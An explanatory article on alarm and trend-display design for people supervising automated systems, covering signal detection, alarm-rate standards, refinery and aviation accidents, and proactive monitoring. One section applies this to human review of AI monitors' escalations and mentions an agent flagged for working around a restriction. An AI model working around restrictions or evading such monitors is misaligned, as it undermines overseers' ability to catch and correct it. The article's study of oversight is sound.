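# Alarms and trend displays for people who supervise automated and AI monitoring systems

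## What alarms and trend displays show a supervisor

People who oversee automated systems find out that something is going wrong mainly through alarms and trend displays. An alarm calls a person's attention to a condition, such as a level above a limit or two aircraft on converging paths. A trend display continuously shows how one or more values have changed over time, sometimes with a projection of where they are heading.

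The person at the screen is a supervisor, someone who leaves the routine work to a machine and steps in when necessary. Supervisors in this sense include plant operators, pilots flying on autopilot, air traffic controllers, and the people at AI companies who review what AI systems have done.

A supervisor watches, notices that something is off, works out why, and acts. Watching takes up most of the time. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for plant alarms, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), has much the same sequence in its model of the operator, who detects, diagnoses and responds. For *Proactive Supervisory Decision Support from Trend-Based Monitoring of Autonomous and Automated Systems*, Smallman and Cook (2013) interviewed staff at an oil refinery and a chemical plant in Texas, and 27 specialists in military drones and other unmanned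 systems. They found essentially the same routine in both fields, where people waited for an alarm and only then began to diagnose, usually under time pressure and with further alarms arriving. Smallman and Cook call this reactive monitoring. In proactive monitoring, the supervisor decides beforehand which few values matter and looks for drift in them before any limit is near. Smallman and Cook acknowledge that a supervisor who picks the wrong values may notice the problem later than otherwise.

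Plant engineers use the word "alarm" more strictly than most people do. Exida's *When is an “alarm” not an alarm?* quotes a definition from the industry standards that covers malfunctions, deviations and abnormal conditions "requiring a timely response". A message that a pump has started is therefore not an alarm, even if it appears in the alarm list. In the same standards, an "alert" is something the operator can look into when time allows. Air traffic controllers, however, call their most urgent warnings "alerts", and outside the plant standards the two words are mostly interchangeable.

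A trend display shows past readings along with the current one. A gauge at 68% looks the same whether the level is rising, falling or steady, so a supervisor who has only the gauge must remember earlier readings to tell which. Smallman and Cook report that some nuclear operators printed out their control screens and wrote later values on the paper, in effect drawing a trend display by hand.

### One tank, watched both ways

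Suppose a tank is 60% full and the level is climbing because a valve has stuck open. The alarm sounds at 80%, and the tank overflows at 90%.

If the level in a tank rises from 60% by one percentage point a minute, an alarm set at 80% sounds after 20 minutes. The tank overflows at 90%, so the supervisor has 10 minutes to act after the alarm. A supervisor who notices the rise on the trend display after 5 minutes has 25 minutes.

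If the tank level climbs by ten points a minute, the alarm sounds after 2 minutes and the tank overflows after 3. If the rise starts at a random moment between checks, a supervisor who checks the trend every 5 minutes has a 40% chance of making no check during those 3 minutes. Some checks within the 3 minutes will also come too early to be much use, since the level rises by less than two points in the first ten seconds.

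So the trend display gives more time when the change is slow and somebody is looking. The alarm does not depend on anybody looking, but in the fast case it leaves one minute, and one minute may not be enough. Plant engineers have a term for the time that matters here. OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*, a glossary from an industrial data-standards body, gives the IEC definition of "allowable response time": the longest gap between the alarm and the corrective action that still avoids the consequence. The arithmetic for the tank is simple:

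time left after the alarm = (overflow level − alarm level) ÷ rate of rise

If the supervisor needs 4 minutes to find and close the stuck valve, no single fixed limit suits both rates. An alarm at 80% is early enough for the slow rise. For the fast rise, it would have to sound at 50% to leave 4 minutes, but the tank is normally fuller than that, so the alarm would sound constantly.

One way around this is to trigger the alarm on a projected value instead of the current one. Air traffic control's conflict alert does this to warn that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes how it works. The designers set a minimum safe distance and a look-ahead time long enough for people to respond. The software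 projects both flight paths over that time and raises the alert if the projected distance falls to the minimum at any point. With a look-ahead of 4 minutes, the same rule on the tank would sound the alarm at 86% in the slow case and almost at once in the fast one. In the fast case the supervisor would still have only 3 minutes to respond, because less than 4 minutes was available from the start.

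### Four outcomes and one threshold

The tank example assumes that every alarm is right. Real alarms work from noisy measurements, and any check by an alarm system ends in one of four ways:

| | Alarm sounds | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Fault present** | Hit | Miss |
| **No fault** | False alarm | Correct silence |

The scheme comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint tones and lights against background noise. Its central idea is that the evidence for a fault overlaps with the evidence for normal running. A pump with a worn bearing vibrates, but so does a healthy pump, some days more than others. The designer therefore has to choose how much vibration sets off the alarm. A low threshold catches nearly every worn bearing but also raises many false alarms. Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms, but the system then misses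 some worn bearings. To reduce both kinds of error, the designer needs better sensitivity, meaning a measurement that separates faulty pumps from healthy ones more cleanly.

Where to set an alarm's threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Allendoerfer and colleagues explain that in air traffic control, a miss can end in a collision, while a false alarm may mean that an aircraft descends unnecessarily. Designers of these systems so accept a low threshold and the false alarms that come with it.

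The look-ahead time of a conflict alert works like a second threshold. If it is short, some alerts come too late to prevent the loss of separation. Allendoerfer and colleagues call these "hit but late". If it is long, the software has to predict conflicts from too little information. In Allendoerfer's example, two aircraft are heading for the same point, but one will turn away in 12 seconds. The software has no access to the flight plan, so it raises an alert about a conflict that is about to disappear. A shorter look-ahead reduces these premature alerts but produces more late ones. FAA's *Getting the Timing Right on CAs* describes an eight-week simulation with controllers to study a shorter look-ahead, after a preliminary field study in 2018 suggested that cutting it from 40 seconds to 30 or 35 might reduce unhelpful alerts without harming safety.

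### How much an alarm is worth

For the supervisor who has just heard an alarm, the useful number is the chance that it is true. This is the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true:

positive predictive value = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Suppose the system makes 1,000 checks on pumps and 20 of them involve a real fault. It catches 95% of the faults, which gives 19 true alarms. Its false alarm rate, the share of healthy checks that set off an alarm, is 5%, so the 980 healthy checks produce 49 false alarms. Of the 68 alarms in total, 19, or 28%, are true.

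The false alarm rate is the share of healthy checks that trigger an alarm, and it is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. Here the first is 5% and the second is 72%. Healthy checks outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so false alarms outnumber true ones even though nearly all faulty checks trigger an alarm. The positive predictive value falls further as the real event becomes rarer, which matters a great deal for AI monitoring.

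The table shows how moving the threshold changes the results for the same 1,000 checks. It holds sensitivity, usually written d′, constant at about 3.3 in all three rows. This measure equals z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a rate into a distance on the standard bell curve. The counts are rounded.

| Threshold | Faults caught | False alarm rate | True alarms | Missed faults | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
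|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 17% | 20 | 0 | 167 | 11% |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 19 | 1 | 49 | 28% |
| High | 85% | 1.2% | 17 | 3 | 12 | 59% |

Raising the threshold from the low setting to the high one spares the supervisor 155 false alarms but leaves three faults undetected. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the pumps and on how answering 167 false alarms affects the supervisor.

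Silence also has a predictive value. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, define the negative predictive value as correct silences divided by all silences. At the middle threshold that is 931 out of 932, or 99.9%. The figure is high mostly because faults are rare. With no alarm system, a supervisor who assumed that each pump was healthy would be right 98% of the time. Manzey and colleagues point out that rare faults lower the positive predictive value and raise the negative one, which makes alarms less believable and silences more so. They also suggest that supervisors get a sense of these two values through experience, and not of the hit rate and false alarm rate that engineers specify.

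### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Compliance means acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance means staying passive when it is quiet. For example, a supervisor complies by closing the inlet valve when the tank alarm sounds, and relies on the alarm by reading the maintenance log while it is quiet. The psychologist Joachim Meyer, who drew the distinction, argued that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reliance. The experiments that Manzey and colleagues review gave mixed results on this, and in some of them false alarms reduced both.

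Acting on every alarm can be sensible even when the alarms' predictive value is low. With 19 true alarms to 49 false ones, it is worthwhile as long as ignoring a real fault does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a needless response. For most safety alarms, ignoring a real fault does far more harm than that. This calculation assumes that the supervisor can only act on an alarm or ignore it. A supervisor with other information, such as a trend display, can check the alarm before deciding. A level that has climbed smoothly for ten minutes suggests a real rise, while a single spike suggests a sensor fault. Checking does take time away from other work.

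A false alarm reports a condition that is absent, as when an alarm set at 80% sounds because the gauge reads 82% while the tank is at 70%. A nuisance alarm is correct by its own rule but tells the supervisor nothing useful, as when the same alarm sounds while the supervisor is filling the tank to 85% on purpose. Allendoerfer and colleagues list several kinds of nuisance alarm in air traffic control, including alerts about aircraft that have no bearing on the controller's sector, repeats of alerts the controller has already dealt with, and alerts about problems the controller is already solving. The last kind is common. In their recordings of conflict alerts, when controllers responded to the situation, they had done so before the alert in 67% of cases.

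Usage of the term "nuisance alarm" varies. Allendoerfer and colleagues also include alerts where nothing would have gone wrong, which signal detection theory would class as false alarms. The two are still worth separating because they need different repairs. Better sensors or a different threshold will reduce false alarms, but not accurate alarms that arrive after the supervisor already knows about the problem. To reduce those, the designer has to change the alarm rule or let the supervisor switch the alarm off temporarily.

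### When the monitor is an AI system

An AI monitor is an AI system that reads the activity of people, machines or other AI systems and flags suspect cases. Passing a flagged case to a human reviewer is called an escalation. For the reviewer, an escalation is a kind of alarm, but it is usually based on a judgement ("this agent seems to be working around a restriction") rather than a gauge reading. The monitor's output can also feed a trend display, such as a graph of how many cases it flags each day.

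Several automated stages may run before a person sees anything. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four that come before human response in the company's internal system: probes on a model's internal activations, a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation.

The four outcomes apply separately to the monitor and the reviewer. Allendoerfer and colleagues note that a controller with an alerting system amounts to two detectors running side by side. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to analyse people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI. When the reviewer sees only what the monitor escalates, the reviewer's misses add to the monitor's. If the monitor catches 95% of real cases and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, together they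 catch 85.5%.

That second percentage depends on the person, and three questions about the person recur in research on plants, control towers, cockpits and AI oversight. The first is workload, or how many alarms or escalations someone can deal with properly. Plant engineers call it an alarm flood when there are more alarms than a person can manage, and commonly put the threshold at about ten in ten minutes. The second is attention. People who watch for infrequent signals detect fewer of them as time goes on. This is called the vigilance decrement, and it matters most for any plan that has someone watching a trend display for hours. The third is response, or what people do when an alarm comes. After experience of false alarms, they may respond more slowly or less often, which is called the cry-wolf effect. Alarm fatigue is the broader decline in attention and response under many uninformative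 alarms, whether false or merely useless.

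## The case for alarms, and how many a supervisor can handle

Engineers in the process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals, have set out the case for alarms more fully than anyone else, in three documents that largely agree. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a body of industrial companies, published the first in 1999. Most engineers call this guide EEMUA 191, and its fourth edition is *Alarm Systems* (2024). The International Society of Automation (ISA) published the standard ISA-18.2 in 2009, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 62682 in 2014.

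A large plant has thousands of measurements with limits on them, too many for a supervisor to watch. The control system monitors them instead, and until an alarm comes the supervisor does other work, such as adjusting the process, talking to colleagues out on the plant and keeping records. This only makes sense if every alarm is worth interrupting that work for, which is why the engineers' definition of an alarm includes the need for a timely response. Siemens, which sells control systems, calls it a cardinal rule that there should be no alarm if the operator does not need to respond.

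An alarm is for the operator, which rules out messages meant for a maintenance technician, as exida notes in *Alarm Management*. The system can still log an event or act on it without calling anyone. The UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds two conditions in *Why is alarm management an issue?*. Every alarm should have a defined response and should come early enough for the operator to carry it out. The tank alarm at 80% fails the second condition when the level rises by ten percentage points a minute, because the tank overflows at 90% and the supervisor has one minute for a job that takes four.

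On this view, alarm fatigue is a fault in the system, and people who stop responding to alarms are behaving as anyone would. After explosions killed two people at the Longford gas plant in Australia in September 1998, investigators found that control room operators routinely ignored alarms. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) reports that the plant had 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident, at about 12 a minute. It concludes that the operators had little choice but to ignore them.

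The argument could easily become circular. If engineers call a system badly managed whenever its operators stop responding, no evidence can count against their argument. They need to define a well-managed system beforehand, which their target rates partly do. They also assume that somebody can decide in advance which conditions will need a response, and at what values. That assumption is reasonable for a tank that must not overflow, but less so for faults that nobody has thought of.

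### Milford Haven

Much of this thinking goes back to an explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. According to HSE, the staff had faced a barrage of alarms for the previous five hours. They received 275 in the last eleven minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds, exida reports. One was a high-level alarm on the flare, which burns off the refinery's excess gas, and the operators missed it.

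An operator who spent only ten seconds on each alarm would have got through 66 of the 275. The system had detected the dangerous condition and raised an alarm for it, but the 274 others made that alarm useless, so a better sensor or a lower threshold would not have helped.

Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes three lessons about alarms from HSE's 1997 investigation report. Operators should be able to tell safety-critical alarms from the rest. Plants should limit alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor. The ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm from the control system. A study by Bransby and Jenkinson, which HSE published in 1998, concluded that the problems at Texaco were widespread in industry and preventable. The first EEMUA guide came out in 1999. EEMUA notes that users of alarm systems wrote it with HSE's help.

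The lesson about ultimate safety limits what even a good alarm can do. Regulators have since allowed companies to count an operator's response as part of a plant's protection, but on strict terms. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm meant to cut a risk more than tenfold counts as a safety system, like an automatic shutdown, and must meet the standard for such systems.

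### How engineers reduce the number of alarms

Work on an existing plant's alarms begins with a written policy, known in the standards as an alarm philosophy, on what counts as an alarm and how to rank one. A team from several disciplines then reviews each alarm against the policy, a process engineers call rationalisation. They ask whether the plant needs the alarm, what the operator should do in response, what happens if the operator ignores it, and how long the operator has to act. If nobody can name an action, the team removes the alarm.

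Reviewing thousands of alarms takes a lot of staff time. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) Safety Centre, therefore suggests that plants whose figures are otherwise acceptable start with the "bad actors", the few alarms that repeat constantly for no good reason and can account for most of the load. *Alarm Management By the Numbers* (VanCamp, 2016) describes a common pattern in which ten sources out of many thousands produce about 80% of all alarms. Kim VanCamp works for Emerson, a maker of control systems, and sits on the ISA-18.2 committee.

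An alarm's priority shows the operator which alarm to handle first when several arrive together. Engineers usually set it according to how bad the consequence would be and how much time there is to prevent it. The standards suggest that about 80% of the alarms an operator receives should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. VanCamp describes how plants end up far from this split. Some never change the default settings. Others rate each alarm by the worst chain of events anyone can imagine, in which the operator fails, the protective system fails and somebody then makes another mistake. Nearly every alarm is then rated critical, and the priorities no longer help the operator choose.

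Two settings, a deadband and a delay, deal with alarms that chatter, or switch on and off repeatedly in a short time. If the tank's level hovers at the 80% limit, ripples can make the reading flicker between 79.8% and 80.2%, and the alarm sounds every time the reading rises above the limit. A deadband of two points stops this because the alarm, once it sounds at 80%, does not reset until the level falls to 78%. With a delay, the alarm sounds only if the reading stays above 80% for, say, 30 seconds. ISA's *Basic alarm design* (2024) is a technical report on choosing such settings.

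VanCamp warns that an alarm with too wide a deadband can stay on long after the problem has gone. A delay reduces the time left to respond. In the fast tank case, where the alarm comes one minute before the overflow, a 30-second delay cuts that time in half.

Suppression by plant state removes alarms that are true but follow from something the operator already knows. When a pump shuts down unexpectedly, the system may raise three alarms, one for the failed pump and two for the low flow and low pressure that follow. The designer can write a rule that suppresses the flow and pressure alarms whenever the pump is off. Similar rules silence alarms from equipment on standby and alarms expected during start-up and shutdown, when many readings are outside their usual range. A wrong rule could hide a real fault. The current EEMUA guide includes an example of a hazard study in which a team reviews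 the plant's operating modes and then the alarms it proposes to suppress.

Last, the operator can shelve a nuisance alarm, which removes it from the list for a limited time. This is useful when a sensor has failed and the repair is a day away. Shelving also makes the alarm figures look better without changing anything on the plant, so VanCamp advises managers to review manually suppressed alarms whenever they review the number of long-standing ones.

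The Energy Institute describes one petrochemical plant that went through such a review. Nine alarms accounted for 85% of the activity, and one of them had gone off 921 times in a week, about once every 11 minutes. The company removed 25% of its alarms and changed another 15%. The number of alarms that were permanently on fell from 30 to eight. But the average rate fell by only 26%, from about ten alarms every ten minutes to between seven and eight, which is still several times what the standards recommend.

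### Where the target rates come from

The IChemE Safety Centre has collected the main targets from the three documents. The targets apply to one operator's console in a large plant with a central control room.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes in normal running | about 1 | more than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | more than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | under 1% | more than 2.5% |
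| Alarms standing for more than about 24 hours | fewer than 5 | more than 20 |

A plant needs the peak figures as well as the average, because the average can hide floods of alarms. VanCamp gives an example in which the average over several weeks was 16.5 alarms an hour, not far above the limit of 12. The rate was 100.7 an hour during floods and 7.9 the rest of the time.

Many plants have had far more alarms than the targets allow. An industry table reproduced by the Energy Institute puts the average at five to nine alarms per ten minutes in oil and gas, petrochemicals, power and other industries, with peaks of 180 to 350. Other surveys have found lower rates. For example, a consortium that studied 37 consoles found a monthly average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation.

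The targets are based on judgment rather than experiments. VanCamp, who helps write one of the standards, says that they rest largely on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and that validating them will take more research into human performance. In an interview for Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010), David Strobhar, a human factors engineer, said that the EEMUA figures were generally consensus estimates and that ISA then essentially reused them.

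The IChemE Safety Centre explains the figure of one alarm per ten minutes by saying that an operator needs ten minutes to assess the situation, correct it and see the reading turn round before being ready for the next alarm. This is plausible for a large vessel that responds slowly, but it can hardly be right for every alarm on every plant.

### Testing the targets

Strobhar was speaking for the Center for Operator Performance, an Ohio consortium of operating companies and control-system vendors that had paid Louisiana State University to test how many alarms people can handle. He and Craig Harvey, who ran the research, describe two experiments in *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, published in Chemical Processing in December 2011.

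In the first, more than 30 engineering and construction management students learned to use a pipeline simulator and then dealt with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms in ten minutes. The researchers recorded the students' accuracy and how long they took to acknowledge each alarm and begin the right action. The alarm rate made almost no difference up to ten alarms, but responses were significantly slower at 20.

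The layout of the alarm list also mattered, but only at the highest alarm rate. Some students saw alarms in order of arrival, with colours for priority, while others saw them grouped by priority. At 20 alarms in ten minutes, the students with grouped alarms performed about 40% better, according to Automation World. They dealt with the important alarms promptly by letting the minor ones wait.

Strobhar and Harvey acknowledge that ten-minute sessions with students are weak evidence about control rooms. For the second experiment they used refinery operators and pipeline controllers, ran each rate for an hour, and raised the rates to 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. They also changed the mix of alarms from equal numbers of high, medium and low priority to the 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low that the standards recommend.

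The professionals took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. A queue began to form at 30 alarms per ten minutes, because an alarm arrives every 20 seconds at that rate and an operator who needs 26 seconds for each falls further and further behind. By the same arithmetic, 15 alarms per ten minutes take up a little under half of the operator's time. Like the students, the professionals kept up their handling of high and medium-priority alarms at the expense of low-priority ones.

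Grouping by priority helped the professionals less than it had helped the students, although 80% of the professionals preferred it. Their skill may explain this, but so may the mix of alarms. The professionals had only one or two high-priority alarms even at 30 alarms in ten minutes, while the students had three or four at ten alarms in ten minutes. If there is rarely more than one urgent alarm on the list, an operator can find it in either layout. When the professionals repeated part of the students' test, their skill made little difference at ten alarms in ten minutes, but at 20 they were about twice as fast as the students.

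Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the EEMUA and ISA targets are conservative. That seems right for the upset figures, though the committee's guesses were not far off. In its 1999 guide, the committee called fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes of an upset manageable and more than 20 hard to cope with. The students began to struggle somewhere between ten and 20 alarms, while the professionals lasted until somewhere between 25 and 30.

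The experiments are much weaker evidence about the target of one alarm per ten minutes in normal running. Strobhar told Automation World that the students' results seemed to contradict the guide, which rates ten alarms every ten minutes "very likely to be unacceptable". But that rating is for a long-term average, and nobody in the experiments worked a full shift. Strobhar and Harvey also deliberately gave participants no other tasks, to find the upper limit. They warn that a target rate means little without an assumption about the rest of the workload.

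The two sources also define dealing with an alarm differently. The student experiment measured the time until the student began a corrective action, while the ten minutes in the IChemE Safety Centre's explanation include waiting to see whether the correction works. An operator can start 20 corrections in ten minutes without knowing which of them have worked.

### Do fewer alarms lead to better results?

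Keeping up with alarms is useful only if it helps the supervisor run the plant. In the 1990s, designers of nuclear control rooms were developing software to filter alarms, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission found that earlier research had not shown that filtering improved operators' performance. The commission then sponsored its own study at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which had a full simulator of a nuclear plant. It published the results in 2000 in *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*.

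Six crews took part, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator from the plant that the simulator copied. The researchers compared three levels of alarm filtering. The first left every alarm in place, the second removed nuisance alarms, which cut the total by about 50%, and the third also removed redundant alarms, which cut it by about 75%. They also compared three displays: tiles in fixed positions, tiles combined with a list of messages, and alarms built into the diagrams of the process. Finally, they compared hiding alarms that the software classified as unimportant until an operator asked for them with moving those alarms to a separate low-priority list. Each crew worked through eight combinations of these features, once with a simple fault and once with a complex one.

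Every crew detected every disturbance and handled it effectively, whichever alarm system it used. Measures of the plant's condition, the operators' actions, their awareness of the situation and their workload showed few significant differences. When the alarm design did have an effect, that effect usually depended on how complex the fault was.

The operators' opinions varied much more. They clearly preferred the most thorough filtering because it made the important alarms easier to find and understand. In 16 scenarios, they did not identify any important information it had removed. They preferred hiding minor alarms to listing them separately, since they thought the second list might distract someone or be read by mistake. But they did not want the hidden alarms deleted, because they used them to confirm what had happened. They also liked fixed tiles, where an important alarm always appears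 in the same place.

The researchers considered whether a flaw in the experiment had concealed real differences, and decided that it had not. They believed the crews had compensated for less helpful alarms by using the plentiful other information in the control room. This weakens the case for alarms, because it implies that a skilled crew with good displays can do without much of the improvement to them.

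This result calls for some caution because six crews are too few to reveal a modest effect. The researchers also designed every version with care and included no deliberately bad one, so the study compares good alarm systems with each other. It does not show how the same crews would have coped with a system like the one at Milford Haven.

A later experiment, also for the Center for Operator Performance, tested a much larger difference in the number of alarms. Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes the test, which used 11 operators from an ethylene plant in Canada. In the simulator, a refrigeration compressor tripped and the operator had to isolate that part of the plant. The operator also had to find a valve that had stuck open while the screen showed it as closed. The trip set off about 250 alarms in the unreviewed system and about five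 in a system that adapted its alarms to the state of the plant.

The researchers also switched a second aid on and off. This program carries out most of the isolation automatically and reduces the operator's moves from about 120 to eight. Each operator worked with all four combinations of the two aids, with a different faulty valve each time. Afterwards, the operators rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. The simulator recorded how much gas the plant flared between the first alarm and when the operator identified the faulty valve.

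Operators reported a substantially lower workload with five alarms than with 250, but the amount flared was about the same. The automation reduced both workload and flaring. The article concludes that response time, workload and flaring fell by 35–70%, but this range combines the effects of the alarms and the automation.

Removing 245 alarms made surprisingly little difference to the flaring. This may be partly because the researchers had told the operators to expect a compressor trip and a valve failure, so the operators had less need of an alarm list to detect them. The flare total would also depend heavily on how fast the operator could isolate the plant, and removing alarms does not in itself speed that up.

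Both simulator studies therefore support only the claim that cutting alarms makes the work easier and that operators want it, which is narrower than what the standards claim. A lighter workload could well prevent mistakes late in a night shift or during an unexpected fault, but neither study tested those conditions.

### Alerts in the cockpit

Airliners also suppress alerts according to the state of the system, as plants do. During the fast part of the takeoff run, the alerting system holds back many of the less serious alerts until the aircraft has climbed away, and it does something similar close to landing. A pilot who heard one during takeoff might try to stop, and braking hard at high speed can send an aircraft off the end of the runway. That is far more dangerous than taking off with a minor fault in, say, the cabin air system. The pilots also can't do anything useful about a minor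 fault in those few seconds. It doesn't yet need a response, so it is not yet an alarm by the plant engineers' definition. While there is room to stop, the system still gives alerts that could justify stopping.

This works when the designers know which alerts will be distracting and when. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, several alerts arrived together in a combination that the manufacturer had not tested. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations and examined the alerts in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

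Both accidents involved a wrong reading from the left angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle is too large, the wing stalls. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the Lion Air flight, and about 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight. The error set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the captain's control column to warn of a stall. It also made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's, and each disagreement has its own alert. The Ethiopian crew also got a general caution. Meanwhile, a program called MCAS, acting on the same wrong reading, repeatedly moved the stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

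To test what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not, Boeing put pilots in a simulator and moved the stabiliser as MCAS would. But it did not simulate the failed sensor, so the pilots had no stick shaker or disagreement alerts to deal with. They saw the trim wheel turning, felt the force on the column and noticed the nose dropping. Boeing assumed that any trained crew would immediately recognise this as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure, which includes switching off the stabiliser's electric motor. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", two grades below "catastrophic".

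Real crews reacted in different ways. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew with the same fault on the same aircraft worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, and landed safely with the stabiliser motor off. The crew of flight 610 countered the nose-down movements one by one, more than 20 of them, but could not keep up with the last few. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim. The switches seem to have been back on shortly before the crash.

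The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately allowed for the effect of multiple alerts on the pilots' response. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, the NTSB was working from preliminary accident reports, and its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed that it had not analysed the accident pilots' actions. The alerts also only partly explain the accidents. The Ethiopian crew seem to have found the right switches, and a false stall warning would have been much easier to survive if MCAS had not been pushing the nose down.

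Even so, the accidents show that meeting the target rate is not enough. The crews faced about four alerts, well under the ten in ten minutes that the standards treat as manageable, but all of them came from one fault and none identified it. The stick shaker was a false alarm, since the aircraft was not stalling when it began. The disagreement alerts were correct, but they directed the crews to checklists for airspeed and altitude when the urgent problem was the stabiliser. A count of alarms per ten minutes does not measure how close a system comes to VanCamp's ideal for a process plant, which is a single alarm for each abnormal event, chosen to give the operator the quickest route to the remedy.

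US rules already required cockpit alerts to be understandable when several occur at once. An FAA team had reported in 1996 that secondary alerts could make it hard for crews to identify the main failure. French investigators found a similar problem in the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, where a series of failure messages did not help the crew work out that ice had blocked the speed probes.

The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to test how pilots respond to all the alerts that a failure can produce. It also asked for design standards for diagnostic tools that tell pilots what to do first. Such a tool has to work out the cause before it can rank the actions, so, unlike a simple limit on a reading, it can misdiagnose the failure. A pilot who follows its advice will also have less reason to look at the other alerts.

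## The case for trend displays

The diagnostic tools that the NTSB asked for can help only after a failure has set off alerts. Advocates of trend displays argue that even a well-designed alarm comes late, because it goes off only when a value crosses a limit, and that a supervisor watching the value drift could have acted before then.

Suppose a controller holds a chemical reactor at 150°C by adjusting a valve on its cooling water, which is normally about 40% open. Deposits build up in the cooler. The controller compensates by opening the valve five percentage points an hour, and the temperature stays at 150°C. After 12 hours the valve is fully open and the controller can't increase the cooling any further. The temperature starts to climb, and at 160°C an alarm sounds.

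A supervisor who waits for the alarm learns of the problem when the reactor is already overheating. With a graph of the valve's position, the supervisor could see after two hours that the valve is 50% open and opening further, and would have ten hours to act before cooling runs short.

### Reactive and proactive monitoring

Burns (2006), in *Towards proactive monitoring in the petrochemical industry*, argues that the best protection against unexpected events is an operator who responds to small changes. Smallman and Cook take three phases of proactive monitoring from Burns: detecting a deviation, predicting the problem it will lead to, and compensating. In the reactor, the supervisor notices that 50% open is unusual for the valve, works out when it will be fully open, and switches to a spare cooler or cuts the feed.

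Smallman and Cook expand these phases into a sequence of tasks and compare it with the reactive sequence, which begins only when an alarm sounds. The proactive sequence begins with a hypothesis, such as "the process is stable", and the supervisor then follows the few values that would show if it were false. They add that reactive monitoring can leave a system running poorly for long periods, in and out of alarm, even if nothing serious happens.

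The comparison is somewhat unfair to alarms. Smallman and Cook's reactive sequence describes what their interviewees actually do with the alarms they have, whereas the proactive sequence describes ideal practice, which Smallman and Cook put together from the interviews, earlier research and military doctrine. Alarms would look better if the comparison used a plant whose engineers had reviewed every alarm.

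Some of the complaints are specifically about poor alarms. Cook and Smallman (2013), in their fuller report on the interviews with drone specialists, *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, describe an alert that appears when a Reaper drone is not close to its assigned altitude. In one flight mode, the aircraft temporarily prioritizes speed over altitude and later corrects itself. The same alert appears when the speed lever in the control station is not fully forward, in which case the aircraft will not correct itself. The pilot has to look through several other screens to find out which situation caused the alert. A graph of altitude would show whether the gap was closing, but the pilot would still need the flight mode and the lever position to know why.

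### Why supervisors like displays that serve them badly

Many control room screens make proactive monitoring difficult, which is odd if it is the better approach. The usual plant screen shows live readings on a diagram of the pipes and vessels, but no history.

Smallman and St. John (2005) argue in *Naive Realism* that people want displays that look like the world because they overestimate how well they see. The brain takes in a small part of a scene and fills in the rest, but people feel that seeing is easy, accurate and complete, so they trust themselves to pick out what matters. The paper cites an experiment in which a stranger asked pedestrians for directions, two men carrying a door passed between the stranger and the pedestrian, and a different person took the stranger's place. More than half of the pedestrians did not notice.

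According to this theory, which its inventors call naive realism, a display can be too realistic in space or in time. A three-dimensional picture of a ship is realistic in space. A gauge that shows only the current value is realistic in time, but a graph of past values is not.

The evidence comes mostly from research for the US Navy. Users preferred small realistic pictures of ships and aircraft to abstract military symbols and expected to do better with the pictures, but they consistently identified the symbols better in tests of naming, memory and search. Many aircraft look alike, and a picture drawn in perspective can make it hard to tell a descending aircraft from a turning one.

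*Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) reviews two experiments on realism in displays that change over time. In one, undergraduates watched a map of 13 or 40 moving aircraft and reported threatening changes, such as a new course or speed. They occasionally had to leave the map for a minute of mental arithmetic. With a live map comparable to the Navy's displays, they correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. Their confidence in their ability fell by 26% after they tried the task.

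Other students had the live map and a table in which software logged each change. They could sort the table, and selecting a row highlighted the aircraft on the map. On the crowded map, they identified changes 80% faster than students with the live map alone, and 40% faster than students who had a simpler table and red circles around the changed aircraft.

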